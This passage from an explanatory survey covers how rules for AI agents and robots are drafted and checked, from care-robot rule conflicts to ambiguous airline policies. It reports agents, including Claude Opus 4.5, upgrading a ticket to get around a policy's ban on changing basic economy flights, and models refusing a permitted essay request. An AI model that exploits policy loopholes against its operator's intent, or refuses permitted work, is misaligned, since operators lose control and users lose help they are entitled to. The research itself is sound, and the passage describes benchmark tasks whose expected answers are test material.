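| Always call | 10/10 = 1.0 | (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4 |
| Call unless the person actually refuses | 10/10 = 1.0 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

If the two values have equal weight, R3 and "always call" tie at 0.7, and someone has to decide how much autonomy to trade for safety before either can be ranked higher. Such a measure is most useful when one rule does at least as well as the others on both values, as the last rule does here, because stakeholders then don't have to agree on that trade-off.

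The numbers depend on a forecast of which runs will occur and on a function that someone has to choose. In a model of taxation, Montes and Sierra base the score for equality on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Like assent, this index is a proxy. A measure based only on final states also omits how people were treated along the way, unless the states record it.

### Rules drafted by language models

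In 2022, Townsend and colleagues left the derivation of rules to people because, they argued, it takes human understanding, imagination and common sense. Feng, Marsso and colleagues gave language models a small part of the work in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024). The models supplied connections between an agent's capabilities that stakeholders take for granted and seldom write down, such as the fact that an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues also mention a 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people understand and repair faulty rules.

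In its collective-alignment project, OpenAI had a reasoning model draft amendments to the Model Spec. The model read the cases in which participants and the ranker disagreed, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. One version read conversations in large batches and another read them one at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially. Separately, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote amendments by hand. A model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each amendment.

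OpenAI found that the researcher could think creatively in ways that the automated procedure could not reliably reproduce. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated procedure did not. However, a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of rankings. The comparison was also informal, and models have improved since the summer of 2025, so the automated procedure may no longer make that particular mistake.

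The circularity would remain even with a better model, because the automated procedure keeps an amendment if it changes the ranker's behaviour in the right direction. It may therefore choose wording that suits the ranker but that people would read differently. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, and it accepts that it could learn whether it had understood them only by going back to them. That would take little work compared with the rest of the project. Until someone does it, a rule drafted by a model or a researcher is a hypothesis about what people want.

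### People who are missing or outvoted

All these methods depend on who takes part. OpenAI's participants had to read English. The care robot's user may have dementia, and the visitor its camera records will never attend a workshop. Townsend and colleagues would invite advocacy groups and community leaders to speak for people who cannot come, which helps, although advocates have views of their own. The newcomers in the *CoVal* test came from 31 countries, and the criteria predicted their choices about as well as the original participants' choices. This result is mildly reassuring about people in other countries who join such studies, but it provides little evidence about people who don't.

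Even people who take part can have their views left out. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues made a short list of up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict, and they warn that this list often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list includes a request to discuss gender equality but does not mention Islam.

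One remedy is to publish the full list too, as the researchers did, so that anyone can see what the short one omits. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. That could work for a chatbot's tone, but an airline can hardly let each passenger choose a refund policy. For shared rules, some claims have to be exempt from the vote. If 95 of 100 passengers are happy to confirm changes by telephone, the five who are deaf still need another way, and a law against discrimination is evidence of that need whatever the survey finds. This is a reason to collect legal norms and opinions separately instead of averaging them.

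Townsend and colleagues expect that consultation will sometimes reveal a deeper disagreement instead of ending one, and that people may have to live with certain moral conflicts. They also doubt that handing a hard question to a machine would settle it, because people would then argue about the machine's legitimacy. In their view, consultation offers a legitimate procedure and a clear record of where people differ. OpenAI is more hopeful in its account of the Model Spec. It grants that there is often "no one morally correct answer", but reports that its staff often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. However, colleagues at one company have more in common than the public does. Calinescu and colleagues say that cancelling the agent can be the right result if stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements. Cancellation is a realistic option for a robot that nobody has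 built yet, but less so for a chatbot that millions of people already use, and keeping the chatbot's old rules also favours one side of the disagreement.

### When proxies and norms miss the need

Once a proxy is in the rules, engineers test the robot against the proxy and can overlook the value behind it. A robot might obtain assent in every recorded case by asking in a way that confused people tend to answer with yes. Rules still need proxies, because a machine can only act on something it can detect. Stakeholders can, however, look for cases where the proxy might not match the value, such as the unconscious person or the user who always says she is fine. They can then judge those cases by the value and check whether the rule gives the same answer. Townsend and colleagues build part of this into their method by re-examining each amended rule, which is how they noticed that their curtain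 rule could cause distress.

Another problem is treating existing norms as evidence of need. Suppose a care home dresses its residents at six in the morning because the night shift ends at seven. Staff expect this and the residents are used to it, so a dressing robot that keeps to the timetable follows the organisation's norms, even though the residents may need another hour of sleep. New kinds of agent also face situations that no norm covers yet, and Calinescu and colleagues observe that stakeholders often lack the experience to foresee how such an agent will affect them.

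Validation is safer if it treats a norm as evidence that other evidence can outweigh, including complaints, health records and what residents say when no staff are in the room. If validation ignored norms and measured needs directly, whoever did the measuring would have to decide what counts as a need and would answer to nobody for that decision. Norms at least belong to the people who live under them. Townsend and colleagues hold that applying a principle always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle itself. In the care home, the group that set out to write rules for the robot might end up changing the staff's shifts as well.

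## Validation: conflicts, gaps and excessive strictness in a rule set

Consultation usually produces rules one at a time, from different people. A fire officer might write the care robot's rule on smoke alarms, and a nurse might write its rule on falls. Each rule may be sensible alone, yet the robot may be unable to follow both. People reading the rules can easily miss such a conflict because it may depend on the order and timing of events. Software can search for conflicts if every rule has an exact meaning.

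### The rule language

The care robot's rules are in the SLEEC language, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, set out its syntax. The usual form of a rule is:

when *trigger* then *response* within *time*, unless *defeater*

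The response can be a prohibition, as in R3's exception. A prohibition always needs a time limit, because without one a single trigger would disable the action permanently. A rule can also contain "otherwise", followed by a fallback in case the robot misses a deadline.

One of their examples is a firefighting drone with a camera. When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. A further defeater cancels both responses if the air is hotter than 35°C, because such heat suggests a fire, and responding to a fire matters more than a bystander's objection to being filmed. The lawyers, ethicists and other specialists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as "if-then-else", mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

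For their analysis, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, remove the "unless" by turning each case into a separate rule. R3 becomes two:

- when HumanOnFloor and humanAssents then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
- when HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

In this version the robot reads the measure when the trigger occurs, so only the person's answer at that moment counts. The policy allows a run if the run respects every rule each time that rule's trigger occurs, and P is the set of all such runs.

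### Four faults

Rules conflict when a robot that has broken no rule can reach a situation where it will break one whatever happens next. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, but another rule forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. This conflict is "vacuous" because it occurs every time a dressed user asks. A "situational" conflict occurs only after a particular combination of events, such as a fall followed by a smoke alarm.

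A rule is redundant if deleting it would leave P unchanged. Suppose two other rules require the dressing robot to signal as soon as a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule then adds nothing. The redundancy does no harm at first, but someone may later amend one version of the requirement and forget the other.

A rule set is insufficient if P contains a run that shows a concern, meaning behaviour the stakeholders want to prevent. For example, the daughter of the care robot's user might worry that her mother will miss lunch altogether. R1 allows this because the robot must put off the reminder if the user is occupied at mealtime, and no rule requires it to deliver the reminder later.

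A rule set is over-restrictive if the system has a purpose that no run in P achieves. Suppose a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for the half hour its designers want. The test is lenient, because one run that achieves the purpose is enough to pass, so a rule set can pass and still defeat the purpose in most situations.

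### A smoke alarm after a fall

R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, while R3 temporarily bans calls if a person on the floor does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues report that these rules conflict, but they give the length of the ban as both four minutes and three, so it is worth working out which alarms cause the conflict.

Suppose the robot detects the fall at minute 0 and the ban lasts *b* minutes. A smoke alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, and R2 gives the robot *d* minutes to call. The call is due between *s* and *s* + *d*. If that period extends beyond the ban, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. The rules therefore conflict when

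*s* + *d* ≤ *b*.

The condition includes equality because Feng and colleagues count the last instant of a ban as part of the ban. With *b* = 4 and *d* = 2, the dangerous alarms are those in the first two minutes after the fall (*s* ≤ 2).

| Alarm (minutes after the fall) | R2 requires a call between | Permitted time with a four-minute ban | Permitted time with a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
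| 0 | 0 and 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | none | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | after 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

If the ban lasts three minutes, only alarms in the first minute cause a conflict. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises from an alarm at any time in the three minutes after the fall, which is too broad for either length of the ban. An alarm at two and a half minutes gives the robot until four and a half minutes, and both versions of the ban have ended by then.

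They repair this by shortening the ban to one minute. The condition becomes *s* + 2 ≤ 1, which no alarm after the fall can meet, because *s* would have to be negative. Any ban shorter than R2's deadline would work, but a two-minute ban would still conflict with an alarm at the moment of the fall, so one minute is the longest safe ban in whole minutes. The shorter ban reduces the user's autonomy, because a minute after she refuses help, R3 no longer stops the robot from calling anyway.

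However, *s* can be negative if the alarm sounds before the fall and the robot has not yet called. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall, the call is due 30 seconds after the fall, while even the one-minute ban is still in force. A robot that reacts promptly to smoke will seldom face this conflict, but it may be unable to avoid it if it reports the same fall repeatedly. If it issues HumanOnFloor every 30 seconds while the user lies there refusing help, each report starts a new ban before the previous one ends, so the ban is continuous. The rules do not specify how often the robot issues the event.

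Giving the smoke alarm priority would deal with all these cases. Calinescu and colleagues let a concurrent smoke alarm override the ban on calls in their account of how the robot should run, but they don't include this priority in the text of R3, where a lawyer reviewing the rules would look for it.

### Checking rules in pairs

*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, a program that checks rules automatically. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation that describes systems as processes taking part in shared events. A special event, *tock*, marks the passage of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then explores every state the processes can reach and checks for conflicts and redundancies.

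When each tock represents one minute and the ban lasts four minutes, one sequence that leads to a conflict begins with a fall and no assent. The smoke alarm sounds after one tock, and two more tocks follow. R2's deadline has now arrived, so its process does not allow another tock until the call is made, but R3's process does not allow the call until another tock has occurred. Nothing further can happen, and the model checker detects the conflict by finding this deadlock.

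SLEEC-TK compares only pairs of rules that have events and measures in common. In the paper's example of a care robot, this left one pair to check, and those two rules conflicted. The team has run SLEEC-TK on seven rule files with 199 rules in all.

Pairwise checking can miss faults that involve three rules. For example, the dressing robot's rule about signalling and its rule about what follows a signal together make the 30-minute rule redundant, but neither implies it alone.

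The model checker's counterexamples, which are sequences of events and tocks (time steps), are also hard for people without technical training to interpret, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). The paper uses a language model to help explain them, though a fluent explanation could be wrong.

### Checking the whole rule set

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses all the rules together. It translates them into first-order logic, in which each event becomes an object with a time attached. R2, for instance, becomes the statement that for every smoke alarm at time *t* there is an emergency call between *t* and *t* + 2. The tool then uses satisfiability checking, in which a solver looks for a run that makes a list of such statements true, with a different list for each type of fault.

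| Fault | The solver looks for a run that respects | and in which | The fault is present if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | all the rules | the suspect rule's trigger occurs | no such run exists |
| Redundancy | all the rules except the suspect one | the robot breaks the suspect rule | no such run exists |
| Insufficiency | all the rules | the concern occurs | such a run exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | all the rules | the system achieves its purpose | no such run exists |

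If a run exists, the user gets it as an example. Otherwise, the solver produces a proof that none exists, and LEGOS-SLEEC uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible.

Situational conflicts are harder to detect because the solver must find a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC searches for a moment when a rule is triggered while other obligations already block its response. For R2 and R3, this happens when *s* + *d* ≤ *b*. Feng and colleagues prove that every conflict found this way is real, but they acknowledge that the method misses some conflicts in which something the rules force the robot to do later blocks the response. A rule set can therefore still contain situational conflicts when the tool reports none.

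*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends resolving conflicts before testing for insufficiency or over-restrictiveness, because the solver leaves conflicting situations out of those tests. For example, suppose the concern is that nobody calls for help when a fire starts one minute after a refused offer of help. Under the original R2 and R3, no run in P contains that combination of events, so the solver would find no run showing the concern. The rules would then appear sufficient even though they conflict in that situation.

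*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) instead translates the rules into classical logic, which makes it possible to check whether they are consistent and to determine what a robot must do, given what it has observed.

### A person who cannot answer

R3 also forbids the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, because she cannot agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness and conclude that there is no run in which the robot calls for help for an unresponsive person on the floor.

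Read literally, R3 is slightly less severe, because after four minutes it neither forbids nor requires a call. But the robot may have lost valuable time by then, and repeated reports of the same fall could extend the ban indefinitely.

In the repaired rule, R3′, the exception has the condition "(not humanAssents) and userResponsive", so the ban applies only when the person responds without assenting. The ban lasts one minute, as in the repair for smoke alarms. If the person assents or does not respond, the robot must call within four minutes.

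The repair needs a new sensing ability, *userResponsive*. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned perception system to check for a response. This moves some of the risk from the rule to the perception system. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for the user's, R3′ bans the call for a minute and does not require the robot to make it afterwards.

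Finding the fault also takes some human preparation. A solver treats *userResponsive* and *humanAssents* as two unrelated yes-or-no values, so it could return a run in which an unconscious person assents as evidence that a call is possible. Someone has to add the constraint that an unconscious person cannot assent. The purpose must also be specific. "The robot can call for someone on the floor" would pass under the original R3, because the robot can call for people who assent.

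### Results from nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine rule sets of 15 to 39 rules each, 233 in total. The rules were for systems that included care robots, a forest-protection agent, a hospital triage system and a driver-attentiveness monitor. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. They then met the tool's developers and judged whether each reported fault was genuine.

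| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The genuine faults in the table of results add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for the same number of rules. The total is uncertain, but the study is good evidence that careful people overlook such faults, since the teams had already discussed and agreed on the rules. The situational conflicts were especially easy to miss because each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 or more measures in the rule set.

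All six false alarms came from concerns that the teams had described too broadly. Some of these judgements required discussion, such as whether it is bad that patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health. The analysis took less than a minute for each rule set.

The people who judged the faults were co-authors, though none of them had developed the tool. The study also had no independent list of all the faults in the rules, so it cannot show what proportion the tool found. Its results support the claim that most of the tool's reports are worth acting on.

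The teams added a rule in about 60 per cent of the repairs and refined an existing one in another 23 per cent. Since a new rule can conflict with the old ones, they would need to rerun the checks after each repair.

Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the tool's explanations, which had listed every measure at every moment, and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved faults faster with it. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because only four people took part and the new version also autocompleted rules as they typed. For insufficiency, the tool now lists rules that mention the same events as the concern. Short lists helped, but a list of more than four rules was not much better than reading the whole set.

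### Faults that consistency checks cannot find

A rule set can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, because checks for conflict and redundancy compare rules only with one another. Suppose the care robot's only rule forbade it to call for help within an hour of any fall. The checks would find no conflict or redundancy, whether the ban lasted a minute, an hour or a day.

The checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness account for what stakeholders want only if somebody has written it down. If nobody had thought of an unconscious person, the solver would have had no purpose to test R3 against. The people who omitted a rule are also the most likely to omit the corresponding concern, for the same reason. Having different people write the concerns, or drawing them from records of past accidents, would help but would not make the list complete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan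 Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they see no settled way to decide when a rule set is "sufficient".

People may still have to decide how to resolve a conflict that a tool has correctly identified. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) used LEGOS-SLEEC on a body-sensor system that monitors patients' health. The tool found a conflict that arises when a patient restricts her consent to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring. Continuing would violate her new consent, but stopping would defeat the purpose of monitoring her vital signs. The tool can identify the clauses responsible, but it cannot determine whether her consent should prevail.

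All these methods also need rules whose meaning is already fixed. The airline's cancellation policy is in ordinary English, so someone would have to decide exactly when travel insurance "covers" a customer's reason for cancelling before a solver could test the policy.

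## Validation: policies that allow more than one reading

An airline can give a new employee a prose policy with gaps because the employee can ask a supervisor, copy colleagues or guess what the company would want. An agent built on a language model usually has only the text. If the text supports more than one action, the agent picks one and may pick a different one for the next customer.

The airline's rule on delayed flights has such a gap. If an eligible customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking, the agent can offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Suppose an eligible customer complains but keeps her booking. On a strict reading, the change or cancellation is a precondition, so she gets nothing. On a lenient reading, the clause only describes the usual order of events, so the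 agent can give her the certificate.

Hongliu Cao, in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, uses the term "policy loophole" for a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text. A policy with two readings describes two sets of allowed runs, P₁ and P₂. A run in both sets complies on either reading, and a run in neither is a violation. If a run is in only one set, nobody can say whether the agent complied until someone chooses a reading. Validation therefore has to compare both sets with the norms. If stakeholders would accept every run in either set, the ambiguity may do no harm. If they would accept only the runs in P₁, someone needs to rewrite the ambiguous clause.

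In a benchmark, a loophole in the policy is easy to confuse with an error in the answer key, which records what the test counts as correct. When the policy has a loophole, the key's answer is one of several defensible ones. A key is wrong if no reading of the policy supports its answer. For example, the key for one airline task lists cancelling reservations that meet none of the four conditions for cancelling as the correct action. The benchmark's maintainers can correct a wrong key without changing the policy, but to deal with a loophole they need to clarify the policy or have the key accept several answers.

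People disagree about whether some cases show an ambiguous policy or a wrong answer key. The key for two airline tasks awarded certificates to customers who had not changed or cancelled anything, and Cao accepts this as one defensible reading of the policy. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, from a university project that tests agents, lists "issuing certificates without required preconditions" among the answers that contradict the policy. Princeton HAL counts known faults of various kinds in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The strict reading, which rules out these certificates, seems more natural because the clause mentions only customers who want to change or cancel, but whoever wrote the key read the same clause and reached the other conclusion.

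### An audit of two policies

Cao audited the airline and online shop policies in τ²-Bench in two stages. In the first stage, before looking at any results, Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. AI tools suggested possible ambiguities, and Cao decided which were real.

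The second stage examines tasks that agents failed. A task counts as affected if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or does not cover the case, and a competent human could defend the same decision. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each attempted 164 tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs.

The first stage found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. Cao sorts loopholes into five types.

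| Type | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy does not cover a situation | 4 | May the agent cancel a ticket and book a new one when it may not change the old one? |
| Silence on an edge case: a clause covers the topic but omits a boundary | 6 | Can a customer who keeps her booking receive a certificate for a delay? |
| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on an undefined idea | 4 | Does a request that "cannot be handled" mean an impossible request or a forbidden one? |
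| Compositional ambiguity: clear rules may or may not combine | 3 | Can a customer upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight? |
| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules contradict each other | 0 | The only candidate turned out to be a wrong answer key |

Five of the loopholes affected results, in seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. The models succeeded in 37 per cent of runs on the affected tasks, compared with 51 per cent on the other airline tasks. They were also less consistent. For each model and task, Cao scored the four runs as 0 or 1 and calculated their variance, which is 0 if all four runs have the same result and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others.

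| Model | Success on the seven affected tasks | Success on the other 43 airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Cao argues that the affected tasks were not simply harder. If they were, the strongest model would have lost the least on them, but GPT-5, the strongest, lost the most. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi would grow from 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points. But the three models succeeded in 9, 12 and 10 of their 28 runs each on the affected tasks, so the argument depends on a difference of a few runs.

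The way tasks were selected also exaggerates the contrast. The second stage confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run, while the comparison group includes any task on which every run succeeded. This lowers the affected group's success rate. It probably also raises the variance, because a model that always succeeds on a task has zero variance. Some failures were unrelated to ambiguity. At least seven of Kimi's 16 failures on affected tasks were runs that broke down, mostly after repeated tool errors. Mistral twice offered compensation because it accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member.

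The study's only author made the final judgement on what a competent human could defend. The study is good evidence that the loopholes exist, because anyone can check the clauses, but weak evidence of how much they lower scores in general. The number of affected tasks may also understate the problem across the whole policy, because most of the other loopholes don't affect any current task.

In the shop, the tools keep both loopholes from affecting the agent's behaviour. For example, the policy allows the agent to call the tool for modifying an order only "once per order", without specifying whether a failed call counts. But a successful modification changes the order's status, and the tools then reject further changes. Cao argues that a loophole affects behaviour only if the text is unclear and the tools leave more than one action open. The airline has a more complex policy than the shop,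 with 24 conditional clauses to the shop's 13, and weaker enforcement, with 18 checks in its tools to the shop's 32. Cao acknowledges that two domains cannot show which difference matters more. Researchers could find out by adding checks to the airline's tools without changing its policy.

### Upgrading the cabin to change the flight

The airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". It also allows all reservations, including basic economy, to "change cabin without changing the flights". Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The agent can first upgrade the ticket to economy, which the policy permits. The ticket is then no longer basic economy, so the agent can change the flight. Each step seems to be allowed, but together they produce the change that the policy denies to basic economy customers.

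A stricter reader could object that "without changing the flights" is a condition, so a customer can change cabins only if she keeps her flights. The policy also doesn't specify whether the restriction depends on the ticket she bought or the ticket she now holds.

Two tasks in Cao's audit depend on these clauses. In one, Ivan Rossi wants to replace a connecting journey from Newark to Los Angeles with a nonstop flight and is willing to pay for an upgrade. In the answer key, the agent upgrades his ticket and then changes the flight. In the other task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance, and the agent in the answer key refuses all three. The models succeeded in one of 12 runs on Rossi's task and six of 12 on the other.

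GPT-5 told Rossi that the upgrade had to come first. Kimi argued that the restriction would still apply after an upgrade, yet in one run it tried the same route for the customer with the emergency. Some failures were ordinary violations. For example, Mistral cancelled the second customer's ticket after concluding that it was ineligible.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, also found the upgrade route. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which called the route "insightful (and legitimate)" although the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. The system card discusses such behaviour under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". Anthropic reported that the model stopped taking the route once the policy made clear that it was meant to block every way of making a modification.

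Sierra revised the benchmark in 2026 as τ³-bench. Cao compared the files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, but no changes to the policy. Sierra had rewritten the customers' instructions. Rossi now explicitly asks for an upgrade followed by a new flight, and the agent is expected to do as he asks. The customer with the emergency now refuses any upgrade, and the agent is expected to turn down her requests. Cao considers these opposite answers under the same clause the strongest evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

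The revised answers are compatible, though. If the policy permits the upgrade route, the agent should take it for Rossi and cannot take it for someone who refuses to upgrade. The two tasks together therefore favour the permissive reading. But this information is not available to the agent, because Sierra put the clarification in the customers' instructions, which the agent does not receive.

Cao proposes adding a sentence to the policy that forbids the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. This gives the expected result in both tasks, but two people with the same ticket then get different service depending on whether they know to ask for the upgrade. The better rule depends on why the airline restricts these tickets. If it wants customers to pay for flexibility, an upgrade fee serves that purpose, and the agent could mention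 the option to everyone. If it wants basic economy bookings to stay fixed, it should rule out the workaround for everyone.

### Searching for faults with disagreement

Nobody can check a long policy against every possible situation, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to find its weak points. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among models to search for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec.

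Zhang and colleagues took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. They also made versions in which the user leans towards one value, for a total of more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models from four companies responded, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. To measure disagreement on a request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger of the two. They called disagreement high from 1.5 upwards, which requires at least two models' scores to be at least three points apart.

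Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each response from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests on which all five responses failed, because this may mean that no response can satisfy the document. All five failed on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests and 5.1 per cent of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within this second set, the figure rose from 0.7 per cent in the group with the least disagreement to 9.7 per cent in the group with the most.

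Some of these cases reveal conflicts in the text. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but to avoid giving dangerous help. If a request has both legitimate and harmful uses and the document does not mention that kind of request, the model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

The statistics are less conclusive. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one response passed on about nine requests in ten, so compliance was usually possible. Requests that divide models may also be harder, and all five models can fail a hard request even when the rule is clear. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a response, the 9.7 per cent figure rose to 49.4 per cent.

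The judges' disagreements can show where a policy needs clarifying. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the response because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec's maintainers could settle this by stating whether omission counts as inaccuracy.

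Agreement among models does not show that a policy's text is sound. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, under which models should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The Spec includes a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company. A search for disagreement alone would have missed this case.

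### Faulty text or different models?

Two models can disagree because a clause is unclear, because the models have different tendencies, or because their outputs are partly random. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on all three. It tests four models on Amazon's real returns policy, which requires most items to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. Combining 40 ambiguous return requests with ten customer personalities gave 400 scenarios, each with seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a denial and a transfer to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of scenarios.

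To measure the effect of chance, Borkakoty and colleagues ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of the same model agreed 44.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 28.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5 per cent for GPT-4.1. Chance, including variation in the simulated customer, therefore explains much of the disagreement. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed on only 21.1 per cent of the scenarios, far less often than two runs of GPT-4.1 did, so systematic differences between the models also contribute.

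Human readers provide better evidence that the policy's wording is ambiguous. Annotators who saw ten of the requests and the policy, but no model's answer, found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per request, and they disagreed about at least one outcome for nine of the ten. The researchers chose 35 of the 40 requests partly because a model's answers to them had varied, so the study cannot show how often the policy is ambiguous for ordinary returns.

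A more direct test is to clarify the text and keep the same models. Borkakoty and colleagues did this on 80 scenarios, and a model acting as judge rated the decisions better on most measures. They did not report whether the models agreed with each other more often, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the text.

Readers can disagree about a policy even when its author has tried to leave only one right answer. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) uses nine prohibitions written not to overlap, so that every forbidden request breaks exactly one. Six models had to identify which prohibition, if any, each of 225 requests broke. With all the prohibitions in one prompt, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 55 per cent, though the models were fairly small.

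Disagreement is therefore a good reason to reread a clause, but it does not prove that the clause is at fault. The reader still has to state the competing interpretations and check that the text supports each of them.

### Methods from statutory interpretation

Statutes can also allow more than one reading, and courts have developed methods for interpreting them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two approaches on language models. One specifies how to read a rule, and the other rewrites the rule.

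The researchers began with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Five models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. The researchers then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, and repeated this with twelve methods. These included a narrow one that follows the wording, a broad one that follows the purpose, and others based on the canons that courts use as rules of thumb. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. However, disagreement fell under many methods for some rules and under only a few for others.

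The airline's upgrade clause shows why giving the agent a method of interpretation may not be enough. A narrow reading permits the upgrade route because it permits each step. A broad reading depends on the purpose of the restriction, which could be to sell flexibility or to keep bookings fixed. Telling the agent to follow the purpose helps only if the airline also states it.

For rewriting, He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy. If a fraction *p* of the interpreters find that a conversation complies, the entropy is

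*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve interpreters and one dissenter, it is about 0.41. A single model acted as all twelve interpreters, following each of the twelve methods in turn. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers measured the average entropy of the best ones on 5,000 new conversations.

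| Original rule: the response must | Revised rule: the response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

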